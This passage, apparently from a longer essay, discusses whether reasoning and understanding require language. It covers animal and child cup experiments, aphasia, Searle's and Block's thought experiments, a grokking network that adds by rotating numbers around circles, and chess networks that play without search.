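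The people in Carroll's and Ryle's examples could all talk, even if they left a step unstated. A dog can't, so if Chrysippus's dog really reasoned, reasoning doesn't need words. Michael Rescorla disputes this use of the story in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009), drawing on robotics to argue that the dog could be working out probabilities on a mental map. Suppose the dog starts with equal odds for the three paths, and its nose would miss a fresh scent one time in ten. After it smells nothing on two paths, the odds are 0.1 to 0.1 to 1, which gives the third path a probability of 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%. On this account, the dog takes the third path because the scent is probably there, and it doesn't need to represent "or" or "not".

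Other philosophers have proposed processes between reasoning in sentences and reflex. Elisabeth Camp argued that animals could think with maps, whose parts combine by rules other than those of grammar. José Luis Bermúdez stayed closer to formal logic but replaced "not" with pairs of opposites such as "present" and "absent", so that a dog could reason from "absent here" to "present there" without a general idea of negation. The simplest explanation is that the dog avoids paths that smell of nothing and takes whichever path is left.

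Chrysippus's dog doesn't sniff the third path, which is the most suggestive detail in the story because it seems to show certainty. *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) describes a 2001 experiment in which Watson and colleagues looked for a similar sign. An experimenter walked behind three screens and left a reward behind one of them. Children aged four to six who had found nothing behind two screens sped up on the way to the last one, as if they now knew where the reward was. Pet dogs slowed down, as animals do when a response stops being rewarded, so they did not behave like Chrysippus's dog on a similar test.

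### Two cups

In *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes*, Call (2004) tested 30 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans with two cups, one of which held food. When he showed them only the empty cup, or shook only the empty cup, which made no noise, the apes as a group chose the other one. Call found no evidence in control tests that they simply liked noisy cups or had learned during the study what the sound meant. Monkeys, dogs, ravens and parrots have also passed versions of this test. In Mody and Carey's version, toddlers just under two chose the correct bucket on 78.5% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

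Mody and Carey point out two ways an animal could choose the right cup that are easier than a disjunctive syllogism. It might avoid the cup it has seen to be empty, with no idea whether the other one holds anything. Or it might treat each cup separately as a place where food may be ("maybe A, maybe B"), rule out A, and search B because food may still be there. Only a disjunctive syllogism would take the animal from thinking B might hold food to being certain that it does, once it sees that A is empty. With two cups, all three strategies lead to the same choice.

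Call later tested whether apes merely avoid empty cups. He placed two cups behind a barrier, hid food in one of them, and left a third cup in full view. He then showed the apes what was in one of the hidden cups and took that cup away. Jones and Call (2025) write in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* that apes preferred the other cup from behind the barrier if the removed cup was empty, but had no preference if it held the food. This counts against simple avoidance, which gives an ape no reason to prefer either remaining cup. But an ape could make the same choices by keeping track of one piece of food and no longer expecting to find it once it had been removed, which requires less than understanding "A or B".

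Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, tested apes on a task with no empty container. They covered the middles of two breadsticks, one intact and one broken, and slid one end of each back and forth. Only the intact breadstick's far end moved too. They conclude from a series of ten experiments that apes show some evidence of inferring which breadstick is whole. In the first experiment, however, only one of 12 apes chose the intact one more often than chance, which suggests that apes may pass the two-cup task easily partly because they see an empty cup.

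### Four cups

Mody and Carey's solution was to add a second pair of cups. Behind a screen, an experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D. The child then sees that A is empty. A child who only avoids empty cups, or who thinks "maybe" about each cup separately, has no reason to prefer any of the other three. A child who reasons by disjunctive syllogism knows that B must hold a sticker, while C and D only might.

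They tested 24 children at each of four ages. The two-and-a-half-year-olds almost never chose the empty cup, but they chose B only 36% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random among the other three. Three-year-olds chose B 58% of the time and five-year-olds 76%. In training trials with a pair of cups and a single cup, the youngest children chose the single cup, which certainly held a sticker, more often than chance, so they could see the value of a sure thing to some extent. Perhaps they couldn't draw the inference, or perhaps four cups were too many to keep in mind.

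Even success with four cups doesn't prove deduction, because probabilities lead to the same choice. Before anyone reveals A, a sticker is equally likely to be in A or B. Afterwards,

P(B given not A) = P(B) ÷ P(not A) = ½ ÷ ½ = 1,

while C and D stay at ½. A child who adjusts probabilities in this way also prefers B, and will do so even if she is not quite sure what she saw. Mody and Carey think that the older children were deducing, since they chose B about as often as they chose the certain cup in training, where no inference was necessary. Still, both explanations require the child to see that what is in A bears on what is in B.

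Children can also pass with a simpler strategy, staying with whichever pair somebody has just touched. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw added trials that detect this strategy. In these, the first cup turns out to contain a sticker, so its partner must be empty and the child should switch to the other pair. Jones and Call report that children don't switch reliably until they are five. Some of the success at three and four could therefore come from staying with the same pair.

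Later experiments suggest that two-and-a-half-year-olds can do more than Mody and Carey found. Children of that age chose above chance when Chan and Ganea told them which cup was empty. In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) found that 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years ruled out alternatives when learning a new word, when learning a fact about a person and when working out who had won a race. Children don't usually say "or" until they are about three, so some seem to make this inference before they use the word.

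Apes do worse than older children. The table compares Mody and Carey's children with chimpanzees on Ngamba Island in Uganda and with 19 apes of four species that Jones and Call tested at an English zoo. A perfect reasoner would score 100% in both columns.

| | Stayed with the pair after seeing an empty cup | Switched pairs after seeing a full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 67% |
| Children aged 2½ | 36% | not tested |
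| Children aged 3 | 58% | not tested |
| Children aged 4 | 64% | not tested |
| Children aged 5 | 76% | not tested |
| Ngamba Island chimpanzees | 48% | 85% |
| Apes of four species | 40% | 69% |

The Ngamba chimpanzees moved away from chance in the right direction, and by about the same amount, in both kinds of trial, as one would expect if they adjusted probabilities roughly. Leahy and Carey propose instead that apes and very young children make a single guess and treat it as fact, rather than representing possibilities. Such an animal might guess that the food is in A and C. On seeing that A is empty, it changes its guess from A to B, and then has no reason to prefer B to C. It will choose B half the time, very close to the chimpanzees' 48%.

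One of the zoo apes, a five-year-old orangutan, did much better. When she made the first choice herself, instead of watching the experimenter remove a cup, she switched pairs after 8% of empty cups and 89% of full ones. But she could have done this by following the rule "stay if you lose, switch if you win". Jones and Call therefore added trials in which they put both pieces of food into the same pair, so that following the rule gave the wrong answer. She then made some of the errors that the rule predicts. As a group, the apes adapted somewhat to the new trials, but they no longer distinguished empty from full cups in the ordinary ones. Jones and Call concluded that the apes could not solve the four-cup task, but acknowledged that so many different trials for so little food may have overloaded them.

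### Chimpanzees that change their bets

The best evidence that apes connect one cup with the other comes from an experiment with two cups. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) hid a grape under one of two cups, let a chimpanzee choose a cup, and then offered half a grape in exchange for it. A chimpanzee that hasn't seen where the grape went has an even chance of being right, so its cup is worth half a grape on average, the same as the offer. The chimpanzees took the half grape more often when they had to guess than when they had watched the experimenter hide the grape, which is hard to explain if they treat their guesses as facts.

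In a further experiment, Jones and Call showed the chimpanzee what was under the cup it had not chosen, then offered it the half grape. If that cup is empty, the chimpanzee's own cup must hold a whole grape, so it should refuse the offer. If that cup holds the grape, its own cup must be empty, so it should accept. The nine chimpanzees took the half grape on about 13% of trials when the other cup was empty and about 71% when it held the grape, and six of them each showed a clear difference.

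The chimpanzees valued their own cup differently because of what was under the other one. Neither avoiding an empty cup nor "maybe A, maybe B" explains the result, because the experimenter had taken the other cup away and they saw nothing that directly concerned their own. Jones and Call acknowledge that they can't tell whether the chimpanzees deduced where the grape was or became more confident about it. Either way, the step fits a broad definition of inference, on which one state supports another, but there is no evidence that it has the form of a syllogism.

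### People who have lost language

Some adults can still reason despite severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with aphasia so severe that they could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "the lion chased the man". The men could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets, in which the order of the steps depends on the structure of the expression. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier described a man with almost no grammar who could still reason about the causes of events and about other people's false beliefs. Some people with severe aphasia also continue to play chess.

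Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. A network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds strongly when people read or hear sentences but little when they do arithmetic. In 2009 Martin Monti and colleagues compared arguments that depended on words like "if", "or" and "not" with arguments that depended on grammar, for example on whether two sentences about who gave what to whom mean the same thing. Participants read both kinds of argument as sentences, but the grammatical ones engaged language areas while the logical ones mainly engaged other areas.

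Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that language "does not appear to be a prerequisite for complex thought" (quoted in Rothschild, *Language and Thought*, 2025). In their view, language mainly serves communication and passes knowledge between generations, so it reflects the sophistication of human thought but did not produce it.

The aphasia studies provide strong evidence about whether an adult needs working language to reason at that moment, but much weaker evidence about whether a person needs language to become able to reason, because these patients had spoken normally for decades before their brain damage. For example, Rothschild notes that research on how children learn numbers suggests that people need a system of counting symbols to grasp exact numbers above three. Varley's patients could still do sums after losing most of their grammar, but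 they had learned to count long before.

A lack of speech also does not show a lack of sentence-like thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that all thinking takes place in an inner "language of thought", which people have before they learn English or French. On that view, a chimpanzee or a man with aphasia could still make bare inferential transitions, which need sentence-like states but no speech. The cup experiments and brain scans are evidence that reasoning does not need spoken or written language, but they do not settle whether it needs something with the structure of a sentence.

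### Lions, giraffes and similarity

Cameron Buckner thinks that animals can reason without language. On his account, a simple inference can be a judgment of similarity, in which an animal places a new situation in a category it has learned and acts accordingly to pursue a goal. *Do animals think rationally?* (Kever, 2017) describes one of his examples, from the Selous Game Reserve in Tanzania. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a lion's skull. The lions of Selous have reportedly learned that giraffes can get stuck or trip in a sandy river bed, and hunt them there.

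According to Buckner, a lioness who sees a giraffe on sand can reason by classing it with the prey she can catch, although it looks far more like the giraffes she avoids. She doesn't need the premises "giraffes stumble on sand" and "this giraffe is on sand". His account also keeps part of the taking condition. He argues that some animals have a "subjective take" on how well an option suits their goal, and an internal signal of how confident they are in it. Chimpanzees may be using such a signal when they swap a cup they are unsure about for half a grape.

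The main objection to this account is that it erases the line between inference and association. If every response to similarity is an inference, almost any trained animal reasons, because associative learning also spreads from familiar cases to similar ones. A dog trained to salivate at one tone, for example, also salivates at similar tones. Animals can also learn by conditioning that two cues together signal something that neither signals alone, and "giraffe plus sand" could be such a pair.

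Buckner can reply that similarity is not enough, and that the animal must also weigh the option against its goal and be able to hold back when its confidence is low. But a strong association can also produce a quick response and a weak one a hesitant response, so the confidence signal must explain something that the strength of the association does not. It would help to know whether an animal that is unsure looks for more information, or chooses differently when a mistake would have worse consequences.

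*Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) distinguishes thinking from learning in a different way. Learning links two events that an animal has perceived, usually over many repetitions, whereas thinking links something perceived with something only imagined and can happen the first time. One of Huber's examples is Rico, a border collie that knew the names of more than 200 objects. When asked for something with a name he had never heard, Rico went to the next room and fetched the one object he didn't know. Repetition can't explain this, though a dog that was simply drawn to new things might have done the same. The lions are a weaker case by this standard, because the report describes a habit they already had, and they may have caught their first giraffe on sand by luck.

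Huber's standard helps distinguish inference from slow conditioning, but it doesn't require a syllogism. The dog Rescorla describes, which reasons with a mental map and probabilities, would meet the standard the first time it reached a crossroads.

### What language might add

Rothschild accepts that animals and infants reason about objects, causes and other minds without words, but asks how far they can get. He argues that language makes general inference, which combines information from many domains, much easier to compute. His evidence comes from artificial intelligence. Language models draw reasonable conclusions about physics, politics and people's motives. Systems trained without language had become very good at single tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go, but in his view none could reason across domains as language models do. For example, no game-playing program could learn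 a new video game as fast as a person.

He explains the difference by how much language leaves out. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits on a computer. Fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft take about 12 million, most of which encode details such as the colour of the thief's coat. A system that predicts the next frame of the video has to process all that detail and learn unaided that ownership and theft are what matter, whereas a system that predicts the next word is given those categories in its text. Chess notation is just as compact but can describe only chess, while language can describe almost anything people care about.

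Rothschild partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. A language model learns a language and a vast number of facts at the same time, so its success doesn't show how much of its ability comes from the compact format and how much from everything people have written down. His claim about other systems also depends on what they could do around 2024. He names results that would refute it, such as a video model that reasons well about causes and numbers without being trained on language.

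He claims only that language could have a transforming effect on people, since they have innate abilities and a lifetime of sights and sounds that language models lack. This fits the evidence from aphasia, because someone can lose language and keep abilities that it helped to build. It would be harder to reconcile with a person who reasoned as widely as other adults without ever having learned a spoken or signed language.

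## Look-up tables and a network that learned to add

People with severe aphasia can reason with very little language. Two well-known thought experiments describe the reverse, a system that uses language perfectly but understands none of it. Philosophers use both to argue that right answers are not enough for understanding, but the two experiments support different conclusions. A small network that adds numbers helps to distinguish these conclusions.

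### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. To answer whether he ate the hamburger, a reader has to infer that he didn't. Some researchers claimed that a program that could answer such questions literally understood the story.

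Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied by imagining himself doing the program's work. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read or even tell apart from Japanese. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand back when certain other symbols come in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the symbols "story", "questions" and "answers", but he doesn't know that. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so according to Searle it doesn't understand the stories either.

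Searle claims that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts the brain as a machine. His objection applies to every program, since a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding what the symbols mean. He says he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he thinks the computer understands nothing, like his car and his adding machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this conclusion about computers from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like information processors.

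The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

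That last step is weak, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. Someone's visual system works out distances from the slight difference between the images in the two eyes, even if he knows no trigonometry. So perhaps the memorised rules form a second system inside the man that does understand Chinese. Searle replies that the English-speaking system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also points out that the only reason to believe in a second understanding system is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. This seems fair, but his description of what the Chinese system knows assumes his conclusion just as much.

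### A machine that stores every conversation

Searle's room example doesn't specify the rules, because he thinks they make no difference. Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) depends on what the rules are. Block was criticizing the idea behind Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first improved the idea on behalf of its defenders, defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

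He then described a machine that has this capacity. Its programmers list every series of sentences that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine always has a sensible reply, so it is intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

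Block denies that the machine has any thought or reason of its own. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly in both games, but his play is no evidence that he is any good at chess.

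None of this depends on whether the machine is conscious. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right, and he doesn't say it would have to feel anything. It wouldn't have to work as people do, either. If humans had traded films and journal articles with Martians for years, and then discovered that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, Block says it would be chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. He excludes the look-up table because its processing lacks a certain "richness", though he admits that he can't say exactly what that richness is.

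So Searle's argument, if it works, counts against every program, while Block's counts only against the look-up table and leaves other programs to be judged by how they work. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects his appeal to inner process and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it isn't intelligent. Such behaviour is hard to find. The machine couldn't discuss this morning's news, for example, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

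### A table too large to build

Block's machine could not exist in anything like our universe. He starts from an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each remark, so that conversations with the same opening share a branch. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but the tree would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block suggests other savings, such as limiting the vocabulary to 850 words or building a machine that only has to match a bored, inattentive person. He grants that such savings only postpone the explosion, since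 every further exchange multiplies the size of the table again.

Block says it doesn't matter that physical laws rule out his machine, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that kind of claim. Those laws limit how much information fits into a given space and have nothing to do with minds. An opponent could redefine intelligence to require giving sensible replies without such an explosion of storage or search. But that adds a condition on how the system produces its replies, which is what Block was arguing for.

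The size of the table matters much more when the question is about a real program. A table of every possible hour-long conversation would be too large to exist, so a program that converses sensibly with anyone for an hour can't be looking up whole conversations, though it may be relying on shortcuts. But when the number of possible questions is small, a table is a realistic explanation of perfect answers, and researchers have to look inside the program to rule it out.

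### A table small enough to memorise

Modular addition is addition on a loop. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because 14 is 2 more than 12. If the loop has 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, then 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The addition table for this loop has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, which a computer can easily store.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of this table, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in its input indicated that 56 comes after 55 or that the task involved addition.

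The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the sums it had not seen, as one would expect of a system that had memorised its part of the table. Its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000.

Researchers call such a late jump "grokking", after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. Although the name implies understanding, the test scores show only that the network no longer depends on stored answers, because the test sums were not among them. How the network now gets its answers can't be determined from the scores.

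### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's procedure from its weights and activations. The network represents numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the procedure doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12.

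The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle of radius 1. The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are about −0.87 and 0.5. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

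These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between c and the sum:

score of c = cos(a + b − c).

The right answer, 2, is at the same position as the sum and scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 are 30 degrees away and score 0.87, while 8 is on the opposite side of the clock and scores −1. The network's answer is the number with the highest score.

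With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five, on which the 113 numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the fastest circle, neighbouring numbers are 166 degrees apart, and an answer that is wrong by one scores −0.97. Other wrong answers score almost 1 on that circle, but they are not the same ones that do so on the other circles, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

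### What happens when researchers remove the circles

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the procedure with causal interventions, measuring the effect on the loss, the measure of error that guides training. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle stage, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single circle. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

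Removing any one of the five speeds from the network's outputs raised the loss sharply. Keeping only the five speeds lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse. The researchers also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Erasing them made the network perform worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

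The network relies on the circles to add, and very little else in it helps. This is stronger evidence than damage alone, which was all that erasing grammatical number in BERT might have shown.

They then repeated the removals on versions of the network from different points in training, and found three phases. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the circles. From about 1,400 to 9,400, removing the circles increasingly harmed its answers on the training sums, which means it was gradually coming to rely on the circles. From about 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared.

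Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Nanda and colleagues included in training, caused this clean-up. The circles produce the correct answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the penalty favours them. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks without weight decay or some similar pressure, grokking did not occur. When they trained on a large enough share of the table, the long delay disappeared, and accuracy on seen and unseen sums improved together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a mechanism that memorises and one that generalises.

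The middle phase is a small real example of the difference Block had to imagine. For about 8,000 passes the network gave the same correct answers to the training sums, while the way it produced them changed. A test on those sums would have missed the change, and even tests on unseen sums detected it late, because leftover memorised answers kept interfering with the new procedure. So on a model-based account the network had begun to understand something by the 9,000th pass, whereas on an ability-based account it understood little until about the 10,000th.

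### The same sums by other routes

Other networks learn the same table differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on a loop of 59 numbers. They use the name "Clock" for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, which must multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. A transformer's attention mechanism makes that multiplication possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the network still learned to add perfectly, but with a different procedure, which they call the "Pizza".

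The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies on a line through the centre at an angle of 30 degrees. So does the halfway point of any other pair that adds to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 0 and 2. Every possible answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza, and the network only has to find the line nearest to the halfway point.

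This procedure works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. The Pizza's scores should therefore be lower for numbers that are nearly opposite, while the Clock's should not. The network with fixed attention did have lower scores for these numbers. With one circle isolated, the formula for the Pizza accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the formula for the Clock accounted for 75%. The network can still get every sum right because it uses several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on the others.

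Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one procedure to the other by changing how strongly attention varied with the input, and the switch was fairly sudden. They also found that, by a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or on curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the procedures behind those arrangements for later study.

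If Block is right, this variety is no reason to deny understanding to any of the networks, because they may differ from one another as the Martians differ from us. But it does mean that perfect answers don't show which procedure a network uses, even in a task this simple. The networks may also be more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both the Clock and the Pizza as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any number below 12 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 2 and 1, the number is 5. In one of the Pizza networks, a group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and together the groups leave only one possible answer.

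The finding extends beyond adding two numbers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking still occurs when networks add as many as five numbers on a loop, although it becomes weaker with more numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer trained to multiply on a loop of 113 turns multiplication into addition, much as a table of logarithms does. Networks that had learned multiplication had earlier seemed to use every speed at once, with no clear pattern, but the paper shows that this was a result of how they were analysed.

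In a loop of 7, for example, 2 is 3² (since 9 is 2 more than 7) and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network only has to add the exponents, which go round a loop of their own. Once researchers sorted the numbers by their exponents, the pattern in the network was as clear as it had been for addition. So failing to find an orderly procedure in a network is weak evidence that there isn't one.

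### What the network gained

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, one language model has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, like the bridge being in San Francisco, and can track facts that change. Principled understanding, the highest tier, replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

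A mechanism can be general without reaching the highest tier, principled understanding. Many language models contain a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the circuit leads the model to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". It works equally well for a random string of words, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts.

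They do count the network that learned to add. It began with thousands of separate sums and ended with one procedure that produces all of them, as well as sums that were not in its training data. It still contains something like a table, since it must store a position for each number, but that table has 113 entries instead of 12,769. The network clearly follows a principle that it cannot state, because its only possible outputs are the numbers from 0 to 112. The trigonometric identities take it from two numbers to their sum, much like Ryle's rails, and appear nowhere in it as premises.

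The achievement is also very narrow. Beckmann and Queloz call the network's understanding "crystallized", because it stopped developing when training ended, and contrast it with the "fluid" understanding of a system that works out a new principle when it meets a new problem. Large language models seem to use several circular patterns even for ordinary addition, and Beckmann and Queloz add that in these models such circuits run alongside memorised answers and shortcuts that can outweigh them. A right answer from a large model is therefore much weaker evidence that it used a principle than a right answer from this network.

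A pocket calculator is a problem for this view. It too relies on true principles, produces an enormous number of facts from a compact procedure and gives right answers to sums that nobody has tried before. If that is enough for principled understanding, calculators have it. Block gives the natural reply that the calculator's procedure came from its designers, whereas nobody put the circles into the network. But designers can be partly responsible for a network's procedure too. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), researchers restrict a network's structure in advance to make memorising harder, aiming to avoid the long wait for grokking. The reply also makes understanding depend on a system's history, which not everyone will accept.

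Searle would say that the network, like his adding machine, understands nothing. His thought experiment applies to it directly. Someone in a locked room could carry out all the network's multiplications with a pencil and hand back the correct symbol every time without ever finding out that the symbols stood for numbers. But he could also do this with the complete table of 12,769 sums. Because Searle's argument applies equally to the network and the table, it can't account for the real difference, whatever one calls it, between the network after 1,000 passes and the network after 14,000.

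Others would say that conscious experience is what is missing. In an example from Chen and colleagues that supports this view, someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but understand this much better, or differently, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Similarly, a child who pictures a clock hand going past 12 seems to have something that a list of sines and cosines lacks.

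In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he thinks they require only what Block calls access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once, and don't require an inner feel. He compares "think" and "understand" with "lift", a word that once applied only to people and animals and now applies to forklifts. The comparison shows that a word can come to apply to new things, but the two sides disagree about whether understanding is like lifting in this respect. Even by Masley's standard, it isn't obvious that the adding network understands, since it has only one task and hardly any parts to share information between.

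A more modest objection, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that the network doesn't grasp why its answers are right. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it relies on geometric facts that connect the sums. But a system can rely on a fact without representing it as a reason, just as a schoolchild can divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying without knowing why this works.

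Woodward's test of asking what would happen if things had been different supports the objection here. Someone who understands why 55 + 71 makes 13 on a loop of 113 can say what it would make on a loop of 100, because she knows how the answer depends on the loop's length. The network can't be given that question, because the loop's length is fixed in the positions it learned for all 113 numbers. It would have to learn new positions to add on a loop of 100.

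## Chess and Go networks: strong moves without stated reasons

The adding network had only 12,769 possible questions to answer, so a table could have given the same answers. But in chess, a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 ways for the two players to make their next two moves each, and almost every game soon reaches a new position. A network that plays well must therefore do something more general than recall stored moves. It could rely on many rules of thumb about what good positions look like, or it could work out what will happen.

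### Searching and answering at once

Most strong chess programs look ahead by searching. They generate positions that could follow from the present one, score the positions where they stop, and work backwards, assuming each player picks the best move available. AlphaZero, which learned chess at Google DeepMind by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, search selectively, using neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. The search produces lines such as "knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 mate", which a person could read as a reason for the first move.

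Without the search, there is only what the network produces in one forward pass, a probability for every legal move.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how well a network can play chess without searching. They took ten million games from the chess website Lichess and used the search engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Then they trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, they ran the network once for each legal move and played the one with the highest estimate.

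In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign hopeless positions while programs play on, that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The network also needed help to finish games it was winning. It has no record of its earlier moves, and it gives nearly the same score to every move that wins easily. In one game, a smaller version chose a mate in five moves over a mate in three, and nothing ensured that its next move would continue toward that mate. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five had an estimated winning chance above 99%.

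Search still adds a lot of playing strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between chess programs, Leela's move-suggesting network was rated 2292 by itself and 2858 with search.

### A future move inside the network

A chess network that runs without a search algorithm might still have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A Lichess program that uses a slightly smaller Leela network, with one forward pass per move, has a rating above 2600, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

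Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own list of numbers at every layer. Researchers looking for information about a move can therefore start with the squares it involves.

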